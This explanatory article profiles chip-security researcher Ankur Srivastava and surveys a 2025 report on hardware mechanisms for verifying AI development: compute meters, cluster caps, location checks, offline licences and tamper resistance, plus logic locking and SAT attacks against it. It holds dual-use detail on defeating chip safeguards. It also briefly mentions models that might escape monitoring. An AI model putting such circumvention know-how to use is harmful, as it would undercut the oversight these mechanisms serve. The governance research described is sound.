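# Ankur Srivastava on hardware-enabled verification for AI governance

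## Srivastava's career and the origin of the 2025 report

Ankur Srivastava is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Maryland who specializes in the security of computer chips. He and nine co-authors wrote *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether computing hardware could supply trustworthy evidence about how people use it to build AI systems. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function secured in AI hardware or its firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) that reports on, or limits, how the hardware is used. A government might want one to check that a company had used no more computing power than it declared, or two rival states might want to check on each other. In both cases the party under scrutiny owns the chips and can open them up in private. The report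 needed people from Srivastava's field because chip security deals with whether a chip's measurements stay reliable when its owner has a motive to falsify them.

Srivastava earned a bachelor's degree from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi in 1998 and a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2002, and joined the University of Maryland the same year. Much of the publication list in the university's *Dr. Srivastava's CV*, which runs to about 2017, covers circuit timing, power consumption and heat, including liquid cooling for stacked chips. In 2012 he published papers on physical unclonable functions, circuits whose random manufacturing variations yield a secret that is hard to copy. He then worked on hardware Trojans (malicious changes hidden in a circuit), and by 2016 he was publishing on logic locking, which adds gates to a circuit so that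 it works correctly only with a secret key.

He directed Maryland's Institute for Systems Research from 2019 to 2024. In January 2025 he took a new post leading the university's semiconductor initiative, which covers research and partnerships under the CHIPS and Science Act, the US law that subsidises domestic chipmaking, according to the University of Maryland's *Srivastava Named Inaugural Director of Semiconductor Initiatives and Innovation*. The same announcement mentions a project on graphics processor security with the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and partners including Nvidia. The IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, elected him a Fellow "for contributions to chip hardware security". The University of Maryland's *Ankur Srivastava elected IEEE Fellow*, from November 2022, lists projects for the Navy, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research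 agency DARPA. The project list in the University of Maryland's *Srivastava, Ankur* describes his group as the "red team" in two Intel-led defence programmes, meaning that it attacks a design to test it.

### How the report came about

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, held a workshop in August 2024 for researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy. Four of the 2025 report's ten eventual authors work on AI governance or for organisations concerned with it: Aidan O'Gara, a doctoral student at Oxford and programme officer at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy; Gabriel Kulp, of the think tank RAND and Oregon State University; Will Hodgkins, of the Center for AI Safety; and James Petrie, of the Future of Life Institute. The other six (Vincent Immler, Aydin Aysu, Kanad Basu, Shivam Bhasin, Stjepan Picek and Srivastava) are university researchers and supply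 most of the hardware expertise. O'Gara, Kulp and Hodgkins are listed as equal contributors.

Srivastava's name comes last, and the last five names are in alphabetical order. His position therefore probably doesn't mark him as the senior author, as it often would in an engineering paper.

Interest in the idea was already growing when the group met. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, explained that keeping AI out of the hands of hostile states and groups by other means could require intrusive surveillance, so policymakers were looking for technology that offered a better trade-off. Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, who attended the workshop but did not help write the 2025 report, had co-written an earlier CNAS report on the subject. Longview Philanthropy, O'Gara's employer, offered between $2 million and $10 million in its *New funding round on hardware-enabled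 mechanisms (HEMs)* for designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and attempts to break them.

O'Gara and nine co-authors posted the report on the preprint server arXiv in 2025. They had a ten-minute spotlight slot on 19 July at the Workshop on Technical AI Governance, part of the machine-learning conference ICML.

The report is a survey and a research agenda. It presents no experiment or prototype, so it is not evidence that any of the mechanisms works. For each mechanism, it reviews earlier proposals, sketches a design, lists possible attacks and ends with open questions. Much of the technical detail comes from work that Kulp and Petrie had published separately in 2024. Engineering research on the mechanisms has also been slow to follow. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still described the mechanisms in policy proposals as "largely unexamined from an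 engineering perspective", and set out a taxonomy of 20 of them to begin that examination.

### What Srivastava can be held to

The report does not list individual contributions, and its note on Srivastava gives only his professional positions, so it is unclear who wrote each claim or which authors hold it. Three people are marked as equal contributors, which suggests that they did most of the drafting, though that is a guess.

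No talk, interview or testimony by Srivastava on AI risk or chip policy has turned up. The closest material concerns semiconductors. In 2022 he moderated a panel called "Hardware Assurance for AI: Friend or Foe?". The University of Maryland's *ISR/ECE faculty organizing, moderating panel at CADforAssurance* (2022) describes the panel's topics as AI as a tool for checking chips and the weaknesses of AI hardware, and does not mention governing AI. He also moderated a panel on computational hardware at an AI strategy event, where the University of Maryland scheduled a keynote on export controls directly afterwards. In the University of Maryland's *UMD Semiconductor Retreat Builds Strategic Momentum*, from November 2025, he describes semiconductors as a field where "academia, industry, and national security priorities are deeply connected". The remark concerns his university's research strategy,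 and it would be a stretch to read a position on AI regulation into it.

A few months after the joint report, Petrie published a proposal of his own. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of independent "security blocks" into every AI chip, each checking for a valid authorisation. This shows which approach Petrie favours. The joint report is the only evidence of what Srivastava favours, and it commits him at least to the view that such mechanisms deserve research.

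### The case for governing through hardware

The joint text starts with compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, its parameters, using a large body of data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that performance follows a power law in compute, data and parameters, so multiplying the inputs by a fixed factor cuts the model's error by a roughly fixed proportion. Developers responded by buying more hardware. According to figures O'Gara and colleagues cite, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, so GPT-4 used about a million times as much as the original GPT.

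If compute matters this much, it is a natural place to apply rules. It also has practical advantages over data and algorithms, because anyone who obtains a copy of a file can make another, while a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the same argument in the interview *on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, adding that advanced chips come from a small number of sources. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures most of them using machines from ASML and a few other suppliers. These firms are mainly in the United States and allied countries. Rules aimed at high-end data-centre AI chips could also leave nearly all other computing alone, since these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000.

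The argument for governing AI through chips works for counting them, but a regulator who knows where the chips are still does not know what their owners are doing with them. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are an attempt to close that gap. The argument also depends on conditions that may not last. The 2025 report concedes that many of its approaches would no longer be sufficient if dangerous models became practical to train on consumer devices. It also notes that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have begun designing their own chips, which reduces the concentration the argument relies on. Meanwhile, factories keep making chips without these mechanisms, and each year of delay adds to the stock that is harder to govern.

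There are also commercial and diplomatic arguments for hardware checks. If a chip could reliably report its location, the US government might see less need to extend export controls to third countries that smugglers operate through, and manufacturers could keep selling there. Nvidia could detect customers who breach its terms by linking gaming cards together for AI training. The authors caution that the confidence needed to roll back existing controls "might need to be extremely high", and they think hardware checks are more likely to help prevent new ones.

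### Four aims and a set of options

The authors assume that large-scale AI computing must meet four conditions if society is to absorb it safely. It must be governable, which they take to mean that access can depend on following shared rules agreed by democratic nations. It must be verifiable, so that outsiders can check a developer's claims about its use of computing resources. The infrastructure must be secure against skilled and well-funded attackers, and the whole arrangement must preserve privacy.

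International agreements depend mainly on verification. A developer who suspects that a rival is secretly breaking a rule has a reason to break it too, even if both would prefer that everyone complied. Reliable evidence of compliance removes that reason, but it can also leak trade secrets. The authors observe that even a fear of leaks could make developers race harder to stay ahead of them, so a careless verification mechanism could undo some of its own benefit.

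The first aim can also conflict with the fourth, because a chip that obeys a regulator gives power to that regulator and to anyone who breaks into its systems. The authors cite the Clipper chip, a 1990s device from the US National Security Agency with a backdoor that let government agencies listen to voice calls. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. The authors' remedies include limiting the checks to the most powerful hardware, publishing the mechanism's design, and requiring several countries to approve any update.

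They do not call for immediate adoption. They argue that hardware takes years to reach production, so research cannot wait until a need is obvious, and that its best role now is to create tools that AI developers and governments "can choose to use (or not use)" later. This position is modest and fairly reasonable, though the option is not entirely neutral. Once millions of chips contain an enforcement function, a future government can use it for purposes its designers would have opposed, so the safeguards have to be in place before that happens.

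### The technical vocabulary

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to do neural network arithmetic quickly by running many operations at once. Most accelerators today are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100. To train a leading model, developers connect thousands of them into a cluster, using high-bandwidth links so the chips can continually exchange intermediate results.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each accelerator sustained an illustrative 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 would perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The number of chips matters to a regulator because anyone who also knows their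 top speed and the hours they ran can calculate an upper limit on the total without seeing the model.

A regulator needs cryptography to trust such figures from a distance. A device can generate a pair of mathematically linked numbers, a private key that never leaves it and a public key that it gives to everyone. The device uses the private key to compute a digital signature *s* for a message *m*. Anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key produced *s* for *m*. The check fails if even one digit of the message has changed, and working out the private key from the public one is not feasible in practice.

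Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its own state or activity, which an outsider can check. The device measures something, such as which firmware it has loaded, signs the measurement, and sends both to a verifier who already holds its public key. To stop the owner from recording a genuine statement and sending it again later, the verifier can first supply a fresh random number for the device to include in what it signs. GPUs and ordinary processors already have attestation features, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a research programme that would build on them. But a signature proves only which key signed the message. If someone corrupts the measurement before it reaches the signing circuit, the device will put a valid signature on a false measurement. And if the owner extracts the private key, they can use another machine to sign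 any message as if it came from the chip.

Those weaknesses are why a trusted execution environment would be useful. This is a protected part of a processor whose code and data the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. Cloud companies use these environments to run customers' software without seeing their data. In AI governance, an auditor could run a test on a developer's model inside one without either party seeing what the other supplied. The H100 can encrypt traffic between a single GPU and the rest of its server, but the authors think that protecting many GPUs together would probably require more encryption hardware on the links between them.

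How much protection a chip needs depends on the threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want. Much of chip security has traditionally tried to protect a device's user from outsiders. Here the user may be the attacker, with unsupervised physical access to the chip, and the authors state that manufacturers did not design the physical security of existing trusted execution environments for that situation. Using a scale from the earlier CNAS work, they distinguish three kinds of attacker: those who spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who spend heavily and do not care who finds out. A company worried about its reputation might belong to the first group, and a state that has decided to break an agreement could belong to the third. A mechanism good enough for the company may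 be useless against the state.

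## How the proposed verification mechanisms would work

O'Gara and colleagues describe four mechanisms. A chip could report how much and what kind of work it has done, prove which other chips it exchanges data with, show roughly where it is, or run only with a licence. All four need a secret key that the chip's owner cannot copy or replace. They differ in what the hardware measures and who acts on the result.

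### Verifiable training and inference

The simplest check is compute accounting. A meter on the chip counts activity, for instance arithmetic operations or clock cycles (the ticks that pace the chip's work), and the chip signs the total with its private key. A regulator, auditor or treaty partner verifies each chip's signature and adds up the totals for the training run.

AI chips already have performance counters, which programmers use to find out why their code is slow, but users can reset them, so they can't serve as evidence. A secure meter is a counter of chip activity that the chip's owner cannot reset or falsify. It also has to keep its value when the power goes off. Flash memory holds data without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so a chip cannot record every operation there. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor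 that stores enough energy for one last save if the power fails.

Suppose a rule applies to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> in 100 days, so reaching the threshold in that time takes about 29,000 chips. The verifier needs a signed total from each one and needs to know that no other chips took part.

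The estimated total depends on what the chip counts. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, but training runs achieve much less because chips spend time waiting for data. A regulator who saw only clock cycles would have to assume the maximum speed. In this example that overstates the total by a factor of 2.5, so a developer who had used 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would appear to be over the limit. Counting operations directly avoids this error. Petrie nevertheless argued in 2024 for clock cycles, because they are easy to track and harder to tamper with.

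Even accurate totals won't show the full size of a run if a developer divides it among several data centres or cloud companies and no verifier sees all the pieces. If someone corrupts the meter, an incorrect number will still carry a valid signature.

### What the compute threshold should be

O'Gara and colleagues take the 10<sup>26</sup> figure from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same number to define the frontier models it covers. The EU AI Act uses a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

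Both numbers are now harder to defend as measures of danger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper that much of the case for governing compute relies on. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At the speed assumed above, 2,900 chips could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days.

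In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposals that rely on verifying compute, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Nesov guessed that matching Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even with the training improvements of 2026. Even if this outsider's estimate is right, a fixed threshold would not keep working, because the same capability needs less compute as algorithms improve. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring more companies and chips under inspection.

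### Checking what the computation was for

Workload classification tries to identify what the chips were doing, which a total does not show. It aims to distinguish training a language model from simulating the weather, and training from everyday use of a finished model. Large training runs use many accelerators steadily at near full capacity, and the chips exchange results in regular patterns. Engineers could write rules to detect these features, or train a classifier on measurements from chips and network switches. The hardware would sign the measurements so that the regulator knew which machines they came from.

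The developer controls the workload and can change it until it no longer looks like training. Classification therefore seems better suited to sparing honest users, such as weather forecasters, from inspection than to catching developers who are determined to cheat.

Detailed workload verification would let an auditor check more specific details, such as whether the training data included material on building weapons or whether the developer ran a promised safety test. The auditor's program would run inside a trusted execution environment, which would sign and release only the result. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a related approach in which developers save snapshots of the model during training for inspectors to check.

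These checks could matter more as compute thresholds weaken. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic wants limits to depend on several measures, including what finished models can do and how well they can escape monitoring. But detailed checks are the furthest from working at scale. Developers split the model and the data across thousands of chips, and only some chips handle the raw data, so a signed result from one chip is little evidence about the whole run. Encryption may also slow training.

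O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a separate security processor alongside the AI chip, so the main chip wouldn't slow down. They don't know how much access that processor would need. The activity counters might be enough, or it might need to read the chip's working memory, which contains the developer's secrets.

### Verifiable cluster configuration

Compute accounting requires the verifier to know which chips took part. Cluster configuration checks would identify those chips and could also enforce a limit on how many work together.

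In the "fixed set" design, the manufacturer assembles a group of chips into a pod. The chips exchange data at high speed only within the pod, and the pod's connection to the outside is deliberately slow. The chips test for changes to their firmware and for extra chips, and shut down if they find either. The design is fairly simple to reason about, but chips in large clusters fail regularly, and a pod that rejects every unfamiliar chip will also reject legitimate replacements.

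The "adjustable cap" design is more flexible. Every chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Each chip can exchange data with only a set number of others, and only an authorised body, such as a regulator, can sign an instruction to change that number. This flexibility requires a remote control channel, which attackers could try to use to raise the cap.

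A cap works by making large training runs too slow to be worthwhile. At the speed used earlier, 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is a serious obstacle, but only about 290 days to perform 10<sup>25</sup>, which is a much smaller one. The trend that weakens compute thresholds therefore weakens caps too.

It is also unclear which part of a cluster should enforce the limit. Management software can monitor the whole network, but its operator may be able to alter it easily, and data centres use different products from different suppliers. Individual chips and switches are harder to alter, but they can detect only the devices directly connected to them. Encrypting all traffic leaving a chip could overcome this limitation, because two chips could then work together only if both had the right keys, and whoever issued the keys would control the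 size of the cluster. Developers might want the encryption anyway, because it would stop an intruder on the network from copying their models. A cheaper alternative is for chips to check each other's identity at random intervals, though O'Gara and colleagues expect that to be less secure.

A weakness of these designs is that a few compromised devices could be enough to connect clusters that are supposed to be separate, whereas falsifying compute totals might require compromising every chip.

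Training spread over many sites is a bigger long-term problem. Cluster limits depend on chips needing very fast connections to train a model together. Researchers are developing methods that need much less communication, and AI companies want to combine distant data centres for commercial reasons. A verifier would then have to work out how many clusters, possibly in several countries and under several owners, had contributed to one model. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to weaken cluster limits and workload checks more than location checks and licences, which work one chip at a time.

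### Location verification

To check a chip's location, a server in a known place (a "landmark") sends the chip a fresh random challenge. The chip signs the challenge and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. In a 10-millisecond round trip, a signal can cover at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It may be much closer, since indirect routes, network congestion and the chip's own processing add to the time. Using several landmark servers narrows the chip's location to the area where the circles around them overlap.

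An owner cannot make a signal travel faster through fibre. Delaying the reply only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be, and a regulator can treat a chip as suspect if the measurements fail to rule out a forbidden location. A 1,000-kilometre circle is often too large to be useful. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so showing that chips in a data centre there are not in China would require a nearby landmark and a round trip of about a millisecond.

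Regulators can get tighter estimates by using data on how long internet traffic usually takes to cover a given distance. These estimates are less secure, because a chip with an unusually direct connection will seem closer than it is. Attackers could also knock the landmark servers offline or interfere with their clocks. The main defence is to use many landmarks and measure repeatedly, and some protocols still work when a proportion of them are compromised. Satellites might be more precise, though data centres would need antennas, and ordinary GPS signals are easy to fake.

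The method locates the chip's private key rather than the chip itself, so it fails if the owner can move that key to another device. It also needs a network connection, but some AI developers want to isolate their most sensitive clusters from the internet.

### The Chip Security Act

Location checks are the mechanism closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that the 2025 report does not discuss, aims to detect the smuggling of exported AI chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require the Commerce Secretary to mandate a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad within a year of enactment. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", as far as practicable with techniques available when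 the law takes effect.

The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections would count, so the Commerce Department could comply without timed location checks. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which gives a smuggler time to prepare.

Congress has not yet passed the Chip Security Act. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. Negotiators were still discussing the Act as part of that package in mid-November, according to Rehman. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip-export bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the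 last approval needed and that the text was expected within days. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, but neither its inclusion nor the version used can be confirmed until the text is published.

The chip industry opposes the bill. Rehman assumes that the March version allows more time than the May 2025 version because of pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group. Bill Foster, a congressman behind the bill, has said that Nvidia privately told him the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 report in *MIT Technology Review*.

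This is a second-hand account of a private conversation, from a supporter of the bill. Even if accurate, it probably settles less than it seems to. A chip can report its location fairly easily when its owner cooperates, but calling this "technically doable" doesn't show that the report can be trusted when the owner is a smuggler.

### Offline licensing

The other three mechanisms mainly produce evidence that someone then has to act on. An offline licence is a signed digital permit that lets a chip do a fixed amount of work before the licence must be renewed. The chip can check the permit without contacting anyone, so offline licences could suit isolated clusters.

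In the proposed design, a licence sets how much work a chip may do, a meter on the chip counts the work done, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Part of this already exists commercially. Through Intel On Demand, customers buy licences to unlock certain functions on some Intel processors.

In the design Petrie published in 2024, a licence contains a device identity *d*, a licence number *n* and an allowance *W*, and the provider signs all of it. The chip accepts the licence if it passes three tests:

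- The signature matches the provider's public key, which the manufacturer stored in the chip's permanent memory. This rules out forgeries.
- *d* is the chip's own identity, so a licence for one chip will not work on another.
- *n* is higher than the number of the last licence the chip accepted, so nobody can use the same licence twice.

The chip then records *n* and allows *W* more units of work. It must store *n* permanently, or its owner could reuse an old licence. O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning a fuse for each licence, since a burnt fuse cannot be restored. This would be impractical for counting arithmetic operations, but it is practical for licences because they are used only every few weeks.

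The size of the allowance is partly a policy choice. A week of work at the speed assumed earlier is about 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. With weekly licences, a stolen chip would soon become useless, but the owner of a 29,000-chip cluster would need 29,000 new licences every week, and a delay at the licensing office could halt a legitimate training run. Longer licences are more convenient but give a thief more time. If licences limit only the amount of work, an owner can save them up for later, so O'Gara and colleagues consider adding a secure clock and an expiry date.

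The signature protects only the licence. If an owner can disable the meter or the throttle, the chip will keep running regardless of what the licence allows. The provider's signing key is another weak point, because anyone who stole it could issue valid licences for every chip in the scheme.

### Privacy and government misuse

A licensing office that can stop dangerous users from running AI chips can also shut down a company the government dislikes. An agency that receives reports from every large cluster will learn a lot about each developer's plans. Hackers could steal the reports or disrupt lawful work. Governments would face the same risks, since a serious agreement would presumably have to cover military AI chips too.

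US officials promoted the Clipper chip as a way to stop terrorists, but it met with suspicion. O'Gara and colleagues expect AI chip monitoring to meet the same suspicion unless designers build in protections from the start.

One protection is that monitoring would cover only the most powerful data-centre chips, and perhaps only risks so catastrophic that no punishment afterwards would be adequate. Ordinary penalties would deal with lesser harms. This is sensible, but as dangerous models come to require less compute, regulators will have to choose between missing some of them and monitoring more people.

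Under minimal disclosure, a chip would reveal only the specific fact a regulator needed, to as few people as possible, and with the owner's knowledge. Compute accounting fits this principle well because the total amount of computation reveals little about the model. Detailed workload checks fit it less well because the checking program has to examine confidential information, even if it never releases it.

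Chips could also enforce agreed rules themselves without sending reports. This removes much of the surveillance but makes the control stronger. A developer can dispute a mistaken report before anyone acts on it, but a chip that wrongly refuses to run disrupts the developer's work immediately.

The most convincing safeguard against a government quietly using a safety limit for political ends is multi-party approval, in which a chip would reject any change to its rules unless several governments had signed it. If the scheme required every government's signature, however, one government could block an urgent security fix. Governments could also agree to misuse the system, which is why O'Gara and colleagues also want legal limits on officials' powers, judicial review and a review of the rules at least once a year.

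## Tamper resistance and the lessons of locked circuits

### Protecting a chip from its owner

O'Gara and colleagues argue that protection against physical tampering must take priority because a chip's owner may also be its attacker. They describe minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, each with a different kind of attacker. In the last, the attacker spends heavily and doesn't mind being caught.

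They also distinguish several kinds of protection that people often confuse. A tamper-resistant chip is too expensive for some adversaries to attack, but not for all. A tamper-evident chip lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but doesn't stop it. A tamper-respondent chip reacts to an intrusion, for example by erasing its keys. They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the means to defeat. Visible evidence of tampering could deter a company that fears exposure, if inspectors can examine the chips. It would do little in an openly adversarial setting, where the chip has to become useless before the attacker gets anything from it.

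One way to resist tampering is to put the chip in an enclosure that detects intrusion. Sensors could measure the enclosure's electrical resistance and capacitance, or a conductive mesh could surround the hardware so that drilling through it would disturb a circuit. Another design broadcasts radio waves inside the enclosure and measures how they reflect. After a breach, the chip could erase the key it needs to start up, as some commercial security modules already do. More drastic responses include blowing fuses or igniting a thin layer of reactive particles on the chip's surface.

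An electronic tamper alarm doesn't work when the chip has no power. O'Gara and colleagues consider backup batteries and even continuous power during shipping, but a physical unclonable function might avoid the problem. Small manufacturing variations make every enclosure electrically unique, so a chip can measure its enclosure at start-up, calculate a secret key from the result and use that key to decrypt the data it protects. If someone cuts into the enclosure while the power is off, the measurements change, so the chip calculates the wrong key and can't decrypt the data. Once the chip is running, the same circuitry can monitor for intrusion.

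Much of the research on defences like these deals with smart cards and microcontrollers, which use very little power. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, runs at gigahertz speeds and combines several pieces of silicon in one package. Its enclosure must let out a lot of heat without giving an attacker a way in, and a sealed box also keeps out the technicians who repair faulty parts. False alarms are also a bigger problem in a large cluster. If each enclosure raised one false alarm every ten years, the 29,000-chip cluster in the licensing example would have about eight a day, and each would ruin a chip if the response were destructive.

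O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has extensively tested existing anti-tamper techniques on high-performance AI chips, and that such tests may be difficult without the chip designers' cooperation. Meanwhile, the electron microscopes and focused ion beams that attackers use to inspect and alter chips are getting cheaper.

### How logic locking works

The joint report's discussion of enclosures draws partly on 2018 research by Vincent Immler, one of the report's ten authors. The report cites none of Srivastava's papers. His best-known work is on logic locking, which also makes a chip useless without a secret, but engineers developed it to stop a different attacker.

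Most chip designers don't own a factory. They send their designs to a foundry, often abroad, which could copy the design, make extra chips to sell or insert a hardware Trojan. A designer who uses logic locking first adds key gates to the circuit. A simple key gate is an XOR gate on a wire, with one bit of the key as its second input. If the bit is 0, the signal passes through unchanged, and if it is 1, the gate flips it. The foundry makes the chip without knowing the key. The designer then loads the key into the finished chip's key memory, which is supposed to be tamper-proof.

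In 2015 Subramanyan, Ray and Malik published a way to find the key without reading that memory. The attacker needs the locked design, which the foundry has, and a working chip, which anyone can buy once the product is on sale. The attack uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, and proceeds in rounds:

1. The solver finds an input for which two possible keys would produce different outputs.
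2. The attacker gives that input to the working chip and records the correct output.
3. The solver rules out every key that would have produced a different output, and looks for another such input.
4. When there are no such inputs left, any remaining key will unlock the circuit.

One observation can eliminate a huge number of keys. Xie and Srivastava report in *Anti-SAT* (2017) that the attack unlocked an average of 86% of test circuits within ten hours, even when key gates added 50% to the chip area.

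### Anti-SAT

Yang Xie and Srivastava had proposed their defence a year earlier, in *Mitigating SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (Xie and Srivastava, 2016). They add a small block of circuitry that lets each round of the attack eliminate only a few keys. The block takes *n* signals from the circuit, written *X*, and two *n*-bit keys, and calculates

*Y* = *g*(*X* ⊕ *K*<sub>1</sub>) AND NOT *g*(*X* ⊕ *K*<sub>2</sub>)

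Here ⊕ means bitwise XOR, and *g* is a function the designer chooses. When *Y* is 1, the block flips the value of a wire in the original circuit and causes an error. If the two keys are equal, both halves of the formula apply *g* to the same input. Since *g* can't be both true and false for that input, *Y* is always 0 and the circuit works normally.

Suppose *g* is true for only one input, as with an AND gate that outputs 1 only when every input is 1, and let *n* be 16. The combined key has 32 bits, so there are 2<sup>32</sup> possible keys, of which 65,536 are correct and 4,294,901,760 are wrong. For any given *X*, only one value of *K*<sub>1</sub> makes the left half true, and *K*<sub>2</sub> can then take any of the 65,535 other values. One round therefore eliminates at most 65,535 wrong keys, and the solver needs at least 4,294,901,760 / 65,535 = 65,536 rounds. In general, the solver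 needs at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> rounds, while the block needs only about 4*n* extra gates, so increasing *n* by one adds about four gates and doubles the minimum number of rounds.

Xie and Srivastava tested the block on its own at several sizes:

| *n* | Predicted rounds | Measured rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 255 | 1.1 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 20 seconds |
| 12 | 4,096 | 4,095 | 5.4 minutes |
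| 14 | 16,384 | 16,383 | 75 minutes |
| 16 | 65,536 | unfinished | over 10 hours |

Each measured count is one below the prediction. Xie and Srivastava don't explain the gap, but it makes no practical difference. The figure for *n* = 16 comes from the proof because they stopped that test after ten hours. That figure also depends on where designers attach the block. When Xie and Srivastava connected a 16-bit block to random wires in a test circuit, where some wires can carry related signals, the attack succeeded after an average of about 11,500 rounds, in under three hours.

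A wrong key makes *Y* equal 1 for exactly one value of *X*. This makes the lock hard to solve, but it also means that a pirated chip with a wrong key still works correctly for the other 65,535 values. Xie and Srivastava recognised this and advised designers to combine Anti-SAT with ordinary key gates, which cause more errors. But other researchers soon developed attacks that look for an approximate key, one that makes the chip behave correctly for most inputs, which would be enough for many thieves.

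### Attacks and repairs

An attacker could also find the Anti-SAT block and isolate it without finding a key. Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues described how in *Security Analysis of Anti-SAT* in September 2016. In the secure version of Anti-SAT, one half of the formula is almost always 0 and the other is almost always 1, and the two meet at a single gate. Few ordinary gates have such lopsided inputs, so the block stands out. The attack worked on every variant of Anti-SAT and took less than two minutes on circuits of up to 22,000 gates. Once the block is isolated, an attacker can run the original SAT attack on the rest of the circuit.

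Xie and Srivastava responded in the 2017 version by disguising the block. They replaced parts of it with look-up tables, small memories whose contents the foundry never sees, and intertwined its wiring with the surrounding circuit's. They proved that these changes don't reduce the number of rounds a SAT attack needs. However, their experiments tested only SAT attacks, so they didn't show that the disguise stops the removal attacks it was meant to prevent.

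*Strong Anti-SAT* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, 2020), also from Srivastava's group, addresses chips that work almost perfectly with the wrong key. It proves that if wrong keys spoil an average fraction γ of inputs, the expected number of SAT rounds is at least 1/γ. This guaranteed minimum falls as a lock causes more errors, though that doesn't prove that every disruptive lock is easy to break. The main rival scheme, stripped-functionality logic locking, did show the trade-off in practice. In simulations of an Intel 80386 processor with a locked multiplier, it could noticeably disrupt most test programs only when a SAT attack needed no more than about 1,000 rounds, which an attacker can complete in minutes.

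In Strong Anti-SAT, the designer picks a few inputs that are important to real software and arranges the lock so that every wrong key causes an error on at least one of them. With *n* = 16 and four critical inputs, an attack on the simplest version takes an expected (65,536 + 4) / 2 = 32,770 rounds, about half as many as for Anti-SAT, but wrong keys cause much more disruption. A larger version added 4.35% to the multiplier's gates, compared with 7.87% for the rival scheme. But the researchers chose the critical inputs from the same programs they used for testing, so the lock might disrupt other software less. They also didn't test removal attacks, although the design still relies on a function and its opposite.

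In June, Han, Xing and colleagues (2025) presented SCONE, which builds on the rival scheme. Srivastava is a co-author, as is Jeyavijayan Rajendran, who helped break Anti-SAT in 2016. SCONE uses an automated solver to help build the lock and an encoder to add inputs calculated from the original ones. On a 16,000-gate processor, the team reported a 350-fold improvement in scalability over the earlier method, along with resistance to five known attacks.

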